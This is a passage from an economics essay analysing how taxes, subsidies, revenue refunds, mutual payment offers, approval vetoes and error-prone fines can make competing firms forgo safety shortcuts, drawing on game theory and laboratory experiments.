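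This game is Chicken. In one equilibrium, A takes the shortcut, pays the tax and earns 4.5, while B is safe and earns 1. In another, they swap places. The tax has halved the number of shortcuts, which may be worthwhile, but assurances of safety can now backfire. With these payoffs, no level of tax produces a Stag Hunt, because mutual safe conduct becomes an equilibrium and safe conduct becomes dominant at the same point, when the tax passes 2.

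### Tax or subsidy

A subsidy *s* for safe conduct raises R and S by *s*, so a firm compares R + *s* with T, and S + *s* with P. The thresholds are the same as for a tax. A government can combine the two, since only the sum *t* + *s* affects the choice. A tax of 2 with a subsidy of 1.1 has the same effect on conduct as a tax of 3.1.

A tax of 3.1 and a subsidy of 3.1 each make both firms safe, but their costs to the government are very different. The tax collects nothing because both firms are safe, and each firm earns 4. The subsidy costs the government 6.2, and each firm earns 7.1. The 6.2 is a transfer and not in itself a loss to society, but it is more than the 4 units that safe conduct adds to the firms' joint profit, and someone has to fund it. The subsidy bill is highest when every firm is careful, whereas steady revenue from the tax would mean that firms were still cutting corners.

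The gap in cost between the subsidy and the tax grows with repetition. *Carrots, sticks and the multiplication effect* (2010) points out that when people comply, a punishment goes unused and can be threatened again, while a reward must be paid each time. Over ten years, the subsidy would cost 62 units. The tax would cost only the inspections, which the subsidy also needs.

A subsidy also makes the industry more attractive to enter. A newcomer with setup costs of 5 would stay out if it expected to earn 4 but enter if it expected to earn 7.1. If even a careful firm adds some risk, new entrants could undo part of the gain in safety. A tax doesn't attract entrants, and it can drive firms out if it fails to change their conduct. If both firms keep taking shortcuts under a tax of 2.5, each loses 0.5 and would do better to close.

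Fairness doesn't clearly favour either instrument. A subsidy makes taxpayers pay firms to refrain from causing harm, including firms that would have been careful anyway. But *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* argues that punishments work badly when some people cannot comply, or when the law requires much more of some than of others, as when only some families must give up land for a highway. Suppose precautions cost a small firm 3 units more than they cost its rival. The small firm would then gain 4 by defecting, so it would keep taking shortcuts and pay the 3.1 tax each time. A tax of 6.1 would make it take precautions but leave it with a profit of 1. A subsidy for the extra cost would be easier on the firm, provided the government could verify that cost.

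### What a refund does to the tax

Governments sometimes make a charge easier to accept by returning the revenue to the industry. If they divide it equally among *n* firms, each firm gets back 1/*n* of its own payment, so a tax of *t* is effectively *t*(1 − 1/*n*). The firm's share of what the others pay works like a flat subsidy and does not affect its choice.

With two firms, an equal refund halves the effect of the tax. In the running example, a tax of 4 would make safe conduct dominant without the refund, but with it has the effect of a tax of 2. A firm that takes a shortcut alone gets 5 − 4 + 2 = 3, and its careful rival gets −1 + 2 = 1. If both take shortcuts, they get all their money back and earn 2 each, as if there were no tax. The game is still a Stag Hunt. The refund weakens the tax less as the number of firms grows. With ten firms, a charge of 3.33 has the effect of a tax of 3.

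Some emissions charges, such as Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, return the money to firms in proportion to their output. If market shares are fixed, a firm's effective tax is *t* multiplied by one minus its share. Under a tax of 4, a firm with 60 per cent of the market faces an effective tax of 1.6, and a firm with 10 per cent faces 3.6. Fischer (2011), in *Market power and output-based refunding of environmental policy revenues*, found that such refunds reduce the incentive to cut emissions when firms have significant market shares. Firms with different shares stop cutting emissions at different marginal costs, and production shifts from some firms to others. The problem could be worse in the running example, where a firm that takes a shortcut wins customers and would therefore receive a larger share of the refund.

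The incentive is restored if no firm receives a share of its own payment. With two firms, A's tax goes to B and B's goes to A. Another option is to pay refunds only to firms that were safe, and to keep the money if no firm was. The table compares the designs using the payoffs of the running example.

| Who receives the revenue | Tax above which mutual safe conduct is an equilibrium | Tax above which safe conduct is dominant |
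|---|---|---|
| The government | 1 | 3 |
| Both firms equally | 2 | 6 |
| The payer's rival | 1 | 3 |
| Only firms that were safe | 1 | 1.5 |

The last threshold is low because a firm whose rival takes a shortcut both avoids the tax and collects its rival's by being safe. It compares −1 + *t* from being safe with 2 − *t* from taking the shortcut too. Emissions charges follow a similar pattern, according to the Norwegian Frisch Centre's *Systems for refunding emissions payments*. A charge refunded according to output must be higher than an ordinary tax to achieve the same reduction in emissions, but a charge refunded according to spending on abatement equipment can be lower.

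If the tax *t* is paid to the safe firm and exceeds 5, that firm earns more when its rival takes a shortcut (−1 + *t*) than when its rival is also safe (4). It then has a reason to hope its rival takes shortcuts, and perhaps to report some that never happened.

### Winning support for the tax

Firms may fight a tax that would benefit them. Under a tax of 3.1, both firms would be safe and earn 4 instead of 2. But a firm that expects its rival to keep taking shortcuts compares the 2 it earns now with the −1 it would get by being safe alone, and concludes that the tax would hurt it.

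In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017), most participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma and then voted on whether to add a small tax on cooperation and a larger one on defection. The taxes made cooperation dominant and raised players' earnings, yet a majority voted against them. Participants underestimated how much the taxes would change other people's behaviour. When the experimenters randomly shifted participants' beliefs about how others played, those who expected a larger rise in cooperation were more likely to vote for the taxes.

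A different design can win over the pessimists. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, started from a game with T = 11, R = 9, P = 5 and S = 3, and asked groups of 120 participants to choose between it and a reform. One reform taxed cooperation by 1 and defection by 4, and 27.5 per cent supported it. Another had no taxes but took 8 from anyone who defected against a cooperator and gave it to the cooperator, and 70 per cent supported it. A third combined the taxes with a payment of 5 to the cooperator, and 41.7 per cent supported it. All three reforms made cooperation dominant and sharply increased cooperation once in force.

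The 8-unit payment is equivalent to taxing every defection and giving the tax to the defector's partner, because the payments cancel when both defect. Someone who expects the partner to keep defecting can get 11 by cooperating, compared with 5 under the old rules. Ghidoni and colleagues caution that the most popular reform differed from the combined one by both dropping the taxes and enlarging the payment. It also gave a lone cooperator more than the 9 from mutual cooperation, so some supporters may have been hoping to receive that higher payoff.

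In the running example, if the tax goes to the careful rival, a firm that is safe alone earns −1 + *t*. This is more than the 2 it earns now when *t* is above 3, which is also when safe conduct becomes dominant. The two conditions coincide for any payoffs, because S + *t* > P is the same as *t* > P − S. If a payment is large enough to make safe conduct dominant, a firm that expects its rival to be unsafe can therefore still expect to earn more than it does now. This holds whether a government collects the payment or the firms offer it to each other.

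### Misjudged payoffs and fines that act as prices

To set the tax, a government has to estimate T − R and P − S, which firms have reason to understate if it plans a tax and overstate if it plans a subsidy. The amounts also change with the market. If demand grows until all four payoffs have tripled, the thresholds rise to 3 and 9. A tax of 3.1, which used to make safe conduct dominant, now leaves a Stag Hunt in which a firm must be 98 per cent sure that its rival will act safely before it does the same. Tying the tax to revenue would help, and so would setting it higher than the estimates require. A higher tax costs careful firms nothing as long as the government never mistakes safe conduct for a shortcut.

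A tax below T − R should have no effect on a firm that maximises profit, but individuals respond more gradually. Two games in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) differ almost as if defection were taxed by 200 in the second. T falls from 800 to 600, P from 400 to 200 and S from 40 to 20, while R stays at 500. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, yet cooperation was 28 per cent in the first and 45 per cent in the second among students, and 42 and 60 per cent among online workers. However, the instructions did not present the difference as a tax, and a small charge can backfire when people see it as a tax.

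The best-known case comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and their contracts specified no consequence for parents who came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. By comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

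Before the fine, an average of 8.0 parents a week came late at each of the six centres. The average was 16.4 over the twelve weeks of the fine, and 18.7 in the four weeks after the centres abolished it. At the four centres that never had a fine, the averages for the same periods were 10.0, 9.2 and 8.3.

Gneezy and Rustichini had two main explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have thought a teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Or they may have feared that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expelling their child, until the small fine convinced them that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation accounts more easily for why lateness did not fall after the fine ended, since parents had no reason to become afraid again. The first also has to assume that people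 keep treating a service as a commodity even once it is free.

Either mechanism could make a low tax worse than none. Suppose that a firm taking a shortcut already loses 1.5 through its employees' disapproval or its fear of harsher regulation. A lone shortcut is then worth 3.5, so mutual safe conduct is an equilibrium without any tax. If the government introduces a tax of 0.8 and everyone believes that paying it is all a firm owes for a shortcut, the informal loss disappears. A lone shortcut is now worth 4.2, and mutual safe conduct is no longer an equilibrium. A tax of 3.1 would still work, and Gneezy and Rustichini likewise accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

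Later evidence on the effect is mixed. In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre and about reporting income for tax, people said they would comply more with a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it was removed. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people do when they are running late, but the original finding also comes from only six centres with a fine.

Experiments with real money suggest that people react to a charge in opposite ways. In *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), participants could take money from another person. When taking carried a fixed charge, they did it less often but took more each time. The total taken fell significantly if the charge was a fee due beforehand, but not if it was an equal fine due afterwards. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task, and those who did not do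 it left a partner with extra work. Requiring them to compensate the partner did not change average performance, because socially minded participants did less and selfish ones did more.

The socially minded participants complied more when the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner. This is a reason against sending a firm's tax to its careful rival, since the firm may then see a shortcut as something it has paid the rival for. How much this matters depends on how far scruples, and not just profit, were keeping the firm from taking shortcuts.

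## Letting the firms pay each other to cooperate

In the running example, a government subsidy large enough to make safe conduct dominant costs taxpayers more than 6 units. The firms could pay each other instead. If each promises its rival the same reward for safe conduct and both are safe, the payments cancel and nobody has to fund them. The economist Hal Varian generalized this idea in 1994 as the compensation mechanism. He designed it for cases where the parties know one another's costs and benefits but the regulator lacks this information, the usual problem in setting a tax.

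### Offers that turn the dilemma into a Stag Hunt

Each firm first makes a binding offer to pay its rival a set amount if the rival acts safely. Both firms then see the offers and choose their conduct without seeing each other's choice.

If A and B each offer to pay the other 2 for being safe, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. If both are safe, each pays 2 and receives 2, so both still earn 4. If A takes a shortcut while B is safe, A pays B 2, leaving A with 3 and B with 1. If both take shortcuts, nobody pays and each earns 2.

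A firm's own offer does not directly affect its own conduct, because what it pays depends only on what its rival does. The offer it receives works like a subsidy of the same size, so the thresholds of 1 and 3 still apply. If A is offered 2, it will be safe only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that B will be safe too. If it is offered exactly 1, it must be certain.

Which offers would firms actually make? A firm wants to pay as little as it can get away with, so an offer has to be worth making as well as large enough to work. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, derived the exact conditions. Qin looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out when the time came. Mutual cooperation can follow a pair of offers in such an equilibrium only if each offer meets four conditions:

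- It is at least the recipient's gain from defecting, T − R. Otherwise the recipient takes the shortcut even against a safe rival.
- It is at most the payer's R − S. Above that, the payer would rather see its rival take a shortcut than pay for safe conduct.
- It exceeds the offer coming back by at most the payer's R − P. A payer with a larger net bill would prefer that both firms take shortcuts.
- It is at most the recipient's gain from defecting or its cost of cooperating alone, P − S, whichever is larger. Above both amounts, the recipient is safe whatever the payer does, so the payer could trim the offer and lose nothing.

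For the two identical firms, these conditions are met whenever both offers are between 1 and 3. Offers in that range also satisfy the requirements that each be at most 5 and that the two differ by no more than 2.

An offer of 2 can last even though 1.5 would also make mutual safe conduct an equilibrium, because mutual shortcuts are an equilibrium as well. B can let it be known that it will take a shortcut if A offers less than 2. If A expects that and takes a shortcut too, B has no reason to switch to safe conduct. The offers therefore involve some implicit bargaining, even though the firms never negotiate.

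The mechanism can also fail. If both firms offer nothing and both take shortcuts, neither can do better by changing its offer alone. A could pay B slightly more than 3 to be safe in all circumstances and then take the shortcut itself, but that would leave A with slightly less than the 2 it already earns.

Rewards cannot sustain mutual cooperation if the gain from defecting is larger than the cost of cooperating alone for one firm and smaller for the other. Suppose A has loyal customers and could capture a large new market, so its T is 6 and its S is 1, while B's payoffs stay the same. B must offer A at least 2 for A to cooperate, and with that offer A would cooperate even if B defected. A therefore has no reason to offer B more than the minimum of 1. But B would then do better by reducing its own offer below 2, so mutual cooperation breaks down.

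Self-imposed penalties would still work for these two firms. Qin considered a firm's promise to pay its rival if the firm takes a shortcut while the rival is safe. In the original example, any promised payment between 1, the firm's gain from the shortcut, and 5, the rival's loss, is enough. Both amounts are also legal measures of damages for breach of contract. Common-law courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that appears to exceed the actual harm, but no payment in this range exceeds the rival's loss.

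### What people did with the offers

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran the first laboratory test. Players met a randomly chosen partner in each round. They played an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma for 15 rounds, then another 25 in which they could offer to pay each other to cooperate. One player had T = 9, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, and the other had 11, 7, 4 and 0. Cooperation rose from 26 to 50 per cent when players could make offers.

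That is a large improvement, but theory predicted cooperation in every round with offers. The game was also fairly easy. Each player's gain from defecting equaled its cost of cooperating alone, so an offer one unit above the minimum made cooperation dominant, and the recipient did not have to trust anyone. Andreoni and Varian found some evidence that players' tastes for cooperation and equity also affected the result.

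Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, ran a harder test with three games in which the offers predicted by theory turn the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so players still had to trust each other. They recruited 144 people at the University of California at Santa Barbara, mostly graduate students or undergraduates with very high grades. Each person played one of the games for 25 periods, changing partners at random within a group of four. In two-thirds of the sessions, players could make offers before choosing whether to cooperate.

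| | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Game 1 shows how the offers work. Suppose player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Without offers | After offers of 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40, 52 | 44, 48 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 8, 60 | 24, 44 |
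| Only player 2 cooperates | 52, 8 | 40, 20 |
| Both defect | 28, 24 | 28, 24 |

Without offers, player 1 gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator, and player 2 gains 8. After the offers, each loses 4 by defecting against a cooperator and also loses 4 by cooperating with a defector, so each should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate.

Minimum offers produced much less cooperation than higher ones, although in theory any offer of 8 to 16 from player 1 and 12 to 20 from player 2 should work equally well. In Game 1, both players cooperated in 3 of 41 cases when at least one of them was offered only the minimum, compared with 69 per cent of cases when both offers were above the minimum but still within the range. Across the three games, Charness and colleagues estimated that a minimum offer reduced the probability of mutual cooperation by 32 percentage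 points, though the effect was negligible in Game 3.

Part of the explanation is risk. If player 2 offers only 12, player 1 gets 40 from either choice when player 2 cooperates. When player 2 defects, player 1 gets 20 by cooperating and 28 by defecting. Cooperating can therefore lower player 1's payoff but never raise it. Resentment may matter too. Player 2 earns 32 more when player 1 cooperates too, but has offered the smallest payment that could work. Player 1 can punish this stinginess by defecting, without earning less.

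Players also responded to how the offers divided the gains. With other factors held constant, mutual cooperation was 21 percentage points more likely when the two offers were identical, and 13 points more likely when they narrowed the gap between the players' payoffs from cooperating, than when they widened it. A narrower gap made players more willing to cooperate only when they gained from it, so the effect was not simply a taste for equality. As theory predicts, the amount a player had promised to pay had no measurable effect on whether it cooperated.

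For two similar firms, these results favour equal offers well above the minimum, such as 2 or 2.5 in the running example. Larger offers cost them nothing if both are safe, since the payments cancel. But the participants, unusually able students who could practise for 25 periods, still failed to cooperate about half the time. Two firms making one large decision would not get that practice, although they would have more time and better advice.

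### A promise that undoes the rival's offer

So far, each player could pay only for what the other did. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked what happens when players can attach a payment to any combination of choices, including their own. They assumed that bargaining is free, that everybody knows all the payoffs and that courts enforce every promise. These conditions are nearly ideal for the kind of bargain Coase had in mind, yet the players may still reach an inefficient outcome.

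In one example, two people each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. If each offers to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contributing becomes an equilibrium.

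But player 1 can do better than offering 2. Suppose it promises player 2 a payment of 1.1 for every contribution either of them makes, while player 2's offer of 2 still stands.

| | Original game | Each offers 2 | Player 1 pays 1.1 for any contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only player 1 contributes | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only player 2 contributes | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
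| Neither contributes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 promises to pay player 2 if player 1 itself contributes, which gives back more than half of the reward player 2 has offered it. The remainder is too small to make player 1 contribute, and player 2 can see this. Player 2 can then either contribute alone and get 0.1 or get nothing, so it contributes. Player 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

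Player 2 has the same opportunity, so the pair of 2-unit offers cannot last. Jackson and Wilkie explain why no other set of promises can sustain mutual contribution. They define a player's "solo payoff" as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises and the equilibrium worst for it followed. In this game the solo payoff is 3, because a player can pay the other just over 1 to contribute alone and keep the rest of its 4. With two players, either one can cancel the other's promises by promising the same sums back, and then add promises of its own. So neither will accept less than its solo payoff, but they cannot both get 3 because the most they can produce together is 4. The only equilibria are inefficient ones in which the players randomise over what to promise.

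The result depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their ranking. Consider 3 each when both firms contribute, 1 each when neither does, and, when only one does, 0 for the contributor and 4 for the other. With these payoffs, the solo payoff is still 3, and mutual contribution can still be sustained.

The running example passes the test too. If A were the only firm able to make promises, it could secure at most 3. It would pay B just over 1 to be safe alongside it, and promise B a ruinous sum if A itself took a shortcut, so that B could be sure A would be safe. Paying B to be safe while A took a shortcut would cost A about 3 and leave it with only 2. Each firm earns 4 when both are safe, so neither can gain by manipulating the other in this way.

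The solo payoff is only a minimum requirement. The running example also passes Jackson and Wilkie's full test, which accounts for the promises the other player must keep in place to sustain the equilibrium as well. It is enough for each firm to promise to pay its rival 1 if it takes a shortcut while the rival is safe.

However, rewards of 2 would not last if firms could make any promise they liked. A firm that expected its rival to offer 2 could promise to make a ruinous payment if it took shortcuts itself, and cut its own offer to 1.1. The rival would still be safe, and the firm would earn 4.9 instead of 4. The firms' conduct would not change, but they would compete over how to divide the gains.

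Cooperation is easier to sustain with three or more players. Every equilibrium of the original game then survives when players can promise each other payments, and players can support any outcome that leaves all of them at least as well off as some equilibrium without transfers. A player can commit itself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it misbehaves. Cancelling that promise would be expensive for any one rival because, with three players, it would have to refund both payments but would receive only one.

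Two firms can use an escrow agent, rather than a competitor, as the third player. The agent holds deposits, releases them on agreed terms, and otherwise has no stake in the game. Under Jackson and Wilkie's assumptions, adding the agent is enough to support mutual contribution in the game where two players alone could not. The agent has to be independent, because a firm and an agent acting together could again undo the other firm's promises. A contract that forbids further side contracts would also help, if a court would enforce it.

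### Small promises over many rounds

Promises of payment can do harm even when the game has a good equilibrium without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken. If player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, they get 1 and 2. If player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, they crash and each gets −10.

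The best joint result is for player 1 to swerve, and this is already an equilibrium. But player 1 can promise to pay player 2 20 if that outcome occurs. Player 1 will then go straight whatever player 2 does, since even a crash would leave it better off than paying. Player 2 has to swerve and gets 0, while player 1 gets 2 and pays nothing.

The trouble comes from letting a player transform the game in one move. Geffner and colleagues propose a slower procedure. In each round, every player may add binding promises to pay for each possible outcome, up to a small cap. A player can promise to give the money to another player or to destroy it. Everyone then sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes no, they play the game with the promises made so far.

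This procedure can produce cooperation in the contribution game. Suppose the cap is 0.25. In each round, each player promises to destroy another 0.25 if it alone refuses to contribute. After eight rounds, a lone refuser would get 4 − 2 = 2, no more than it gets by contributing, so mutual contribution is an equilibrium. The players then stop adding promises, both contribute, and neither destroys any money.

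If one player departs from the plan, the other votes to stop and refuses to contribute. This threat is credible because mutual refusal remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who contributed alone would lose 1, and a rival can offset no more than 0.25 of that loss in a single round. Player 1 therefore has no time to build up the 1.1-unit promise it used before to exploit player 2. If it tried, its payoff would fall from 2 to about 0.

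Geffner and colleagues proved a general version for games with any finite number of players and actions. The players need a "non-degenerate" Nash equilibrium to fall back on, which roughly means that a small change in payoffs shifts it only slightly and cannot make it disappear. If the players do not randomise, this requires each of them to lose something by switching alone. If a division of the largest total payoff the players could achieve together gives each of them strictly more than the fallback, then for some sufficiently small cap the procedure has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly that division.

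In the running example, the firms can use both taking shortcuts as a fallback, because a firm that is safe alone loses 3. They can therefore reach any split of their joint 8 units that gives each firm more than 2, such as 4 each or 5.5 and 2.5.

The condition on the fallback matters. Geffner and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 5 each in an equilibrium that one of them can destroy with its first small promise. That player can then stop the process and force an outcome worth at least 9 to itself and about 2 to the other.

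The procedure takes more rounds when the cap is smaller, the payoffs are larger, or there are more players or actions. The theorem guarantees that a small enough cap exists but gives no value for it, and an industry would have to choose one in advance.

A harder problem is that the theorem shows only what players could achieve. They might settle on different divisions, or somebody might stop after the first round, leaving them near where they began. Geffner and colleagues think these risks are limited, because players whose interests are aligned tend to avoid wasteful outcomes, and they suggest agreeing on a default such as an equal split. The experiments with Varian's mechanism give some reason for caution, because players had only one round of offers to work out and still often failed to cooperate, even when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium that both preferred. The same experiments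 support the equal split, since players cooperated most often after identical offers.

### A veto instead of a payment

Players can also protect themselves without promising money. Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa (2017), in *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a procedure in which both players first choose whether to cooperate, then see each other's choice and approve or reject it. The choices stand if both players approve; otherwise, both get the payoff from mutual defection.

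In the running example, a firm that was safe while its rival took a shortcut would use its veto and get 2 instead of −1. A firm that takes a shortcut can therefore expect to get 2 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by exploiting a careful rival. A safe firm gets 4 if its rival is also safe and both approve, and 2 otherwise. Being safe is never worse than taking a shortcut and is sometimes better, so a firm can choose it without trusting its rival.

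The experiment at Osaka University used a game with T = 17, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 7. Sixty people played with the approval stage, 60 with Varian's mechanism and 20 with neither. Each person played 19 periods, with a different partner each time.

| | First period | All periods |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mechanism | 90% | 93.2% |
| Varian's compensation mechanism | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| No mechanism | – | 7.9% |

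Varian's mechanism did better here than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because the players had identical payoffs and so no unequal result to dispute. As in Andreoni and Varian's game, the gain from defecting equaled the loss from cooperating alone, so an offer slightly above the minimum made cooperation the dominant strategy. Even with that advantage, Varian's mechanism did worse than the approval mechanism, most clearly in the first eleven periods and less consistently after that.

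Saijo and colleagues attribute the difference to simplicity. A player with a veto must think through four possible situations, whereas a player who can make offers must consider how the other will respond to each of many possible offers. In theory, universal rejection is also an equilibrium under the veto, because a player who expects their partner to reject everything gains nothing by approving. Players rarely behaved this way, and 531 of 570 encounters ended with both players cooperating and both approving.

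Firms would find a veto harder to use than students did. In the laboratory, a rejection replaced payoffs of 17 and 7 with 10 each. A company that has launched a product without testing it may already have taken its rival's customers, and the rival cannot recover what it spent on precautions. Approval would have to come before launch, when a rejection could still deny the careless firm its lead. Firms planning a joint project could use a veto more easily, because either can withdraw after seeing the other's proposal and before much money is at stake.

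### What the promises depend on

A payment between competitors first has to be legal. Jackson and Wilkie found that two firms competing on price could use side payments to keep prices at the monopoly level, at their customers' expense. Charness and colleagues drew the same lesson from their experiments and urged lawmakers to ensure that such contracts are illegal where cooperation harms the public. A court would therefore have to know that the firms were paying each other for precautions and not for high prices.

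The firms also need to know each other's payoffs fairly well. Suppose each offers the other 2, and A believes B gains 1 from taking a shortcut against a safe rival, when B actually gains 2.5. B will then take the shortcut. If A stays safe because it expects B to do the same, A will get 1 instead of 4. Each firm has a reason to exaggerate the payment it needs, much as it would when asking a government for a subsidy.

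Above all, the promises must be binding, because once B has been safe, A would rather keep the 2 units it promised. If B expects this, the offer has no effect and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. Firms can solve this by depositing the money with an escrow agent before they act, as parties to construction and property deals often do. Without a court or an agent, they would have to rely on their future dealings being valuable enough to make each firm pay what it promised.

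The court or agent must also be able to tell what the firms did, because B gains 2 by claiming it was safe and A saves 2 by denying it. In the experiments, a computer recorded every choice. Jackson and Wilkie assume a court can observe the players' actions, and Qin's model also lets payments depend directly on them. Charness and colleagues suggest that partners in a joint venture who cannot monitor effort might pay for something related to it, such as a specific investment. A safety contract could similarly pay for hiring testers or completing a list of tests, but a firm might do both and then ignore the results.

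Even moderate errors can make the arrangement fail. Suppose each firm has offered 2 units, and the agent always pays a firm that was safe but also pays 60 per cent of the time when the firm took a shortcut. A safe firm then receives 2 units, while a firm that takes a shortcut receives 1.2 on average. The difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 unit a firm gains by taking a shortcut against a safe rival, so both firms go back to taking shortcuts.

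## Setting penalties when evidence of a shortcut is unreliable

An inspector's mistakes can make a tax ineffective, just as an escrow agent's mistakes can ruin a bargain between two firms. The tax thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 in the running example are based on the assumption that the government always knows who took a shortcut. More often it has only a warning sign, such as a failed audit or an employee's complaint.

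Let *q* be the detection rate, meaning the probability of a sign after a shortcut, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability of a sign after safe conduct. If each sign costs a firm a fine *F*, the firm expects to pay *qF* after a shortcut and *fF* after safe conduct. Only the difference affects its choice, so the fine deters shortcuts only if

(*q* − *f*)*F* ≥ the incentive needed.

Suppose *q* is 0.30 and *f* is 0.05. The difference is 0.25, so a fine has to be four times as large as a tax on conduct the government can see.

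| Fine | Equivalent tax | Average payment after a shortcut | Average payment after safe conduct | What the fine achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Mutual safe conduct becomes an equilibrium |
| 8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | Mutual safe conduct becomes risk-dominant |
| 12 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Safe conduct becomes dominant |

If *q* equals *f*, a fine of any size has the same expected cost whether or not a firm takes the shortcut, so it deters nothing. A reward for a clean record fails for the same reason. Some signs are more common when firms don't take shortcuts. For example, a firm that tests thoroughly may record more near misses than one that barely tests, and a fine on recorded near misses would then make shortcuts more attractive.

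The size of the fine depends on the difference between *q* and *f*, but the amount a careful firm expects to pay depends on their ratio. It equals the incentive needed divided by (*q*/*f* − 1). Suppose one sign appears after 3 per cent of shortcuts and 0.1 per cent of safe conduct. An incentive of 1 then requires a fine of about 34, but a careful firm expects to pay only 0.03. If another sign appears after 90 per cent of shortcuts and 60 per cent of safe conduct, the same incentive requires a fine of only 3.3, but a careful firm expects to pay 2. That leaves it with 2 of its 4 units of profit, no more than it would earn if there were no fine and both firms took shortcuts.

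A reward for each period without a sign costs far more than the equivalent fine, as does a subsidy for safe conduct. With the original rates, a reward of 12 would make safe conduct dominant, but careful firms would collect it 95 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 11.4 per firm. Combining a smaller reward with a fine is cheaper. If a firm receives 0.6 for a clean period and pays 11.4 after a sign, the two outcomes still differ by 12, and a careful firm breaks even on average.

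### Fines on firms that did nothing wrong

If the fine works, both firms are safe, so every fine falls on an innocent firm. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, at least one of the two firms pays in almost 10 per cent of periods. The government still has to collect these fines, because firms that expect it to relent have no reason to be careful.

This is awkward for a court, which wants to know how likely it is that the accused firm took a shortcut. If half of all firms take shortcuts, a firm that shows the sign is 86 per cent likely to be guilty. If only one in twenty does, the figure is 24 per cent. A fine that deters more firms makes shortcuts rarer, so it also weakens the case against each firm that has to pay it.

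Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derive the same condition for a person deciding whether to commit a crime. It implies, as the economist Ivan Png showed in 1986, that punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty weaken deterrence equally. In the running example, lowering *q* to 0.25 or raising *f* to 0.10 reduces the difference to 0.20, so the smallest useful fine rises from 4 to 5. But a careful firm expects to pay 0.25 if *q* falls and 0.5 if *f* rises, which might lead a firm with thin profits to leave the market.

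Png's result also assumes that people care only about average outcomes. If people dislike risk, false alarms weaken deterrence more than missed offences do, because an honest person has forgone the gain from crime and is therefore poorer when fined. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this in two experiments in which participants could steal from one another under different probabilities of error. Both errors weakened deterrence, and false alarms weakened it more. The difference disappeared when they held constant the expected benefit of stealing, adjusted for risk aversion, so they found no sign that a special dislike of unjust punishment had contributed to it.

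Some false alarms may not weaken deterrence. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, questioned the usual view that wrongful convictions do so, based on cases of mistaken identity. If inspectors find a real shortcut but blame the wrong firm, a firm faces that risk whether or not it takes a shortcut itself, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. This holds only if a firm wrongly blamed for another's shortcut can also be penalized for its own.

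A government can reduce false alarms by demanding more proof, but it then catches fewer shortcuts. Suppose it can obtain two signs, each with the original error rates, and their errors are independent.

| When the firm pays | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fine needed for an incentive of 1 | Careful firm's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If either sign appears | 51% | 9.75% | 2.4 | 0.24 |
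| If the only sign used appears | 30% | 5% | 4 | 0.20 |
| If both signs appear | 9% | 0.25% | 11.4 | 0.03 |

The strictest standard is the kindest to careful firms, provided that a firm can pay 11.4.

### Large fines, rare inspections and empty pockets

Inspections cost money, while a government can raise a fine for almost nothing. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) showed that if offenders care only about the average penalty, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged and saves money on police and courts. By the same logic, the best policy is a very high fine with a probability of conviction close to zero.

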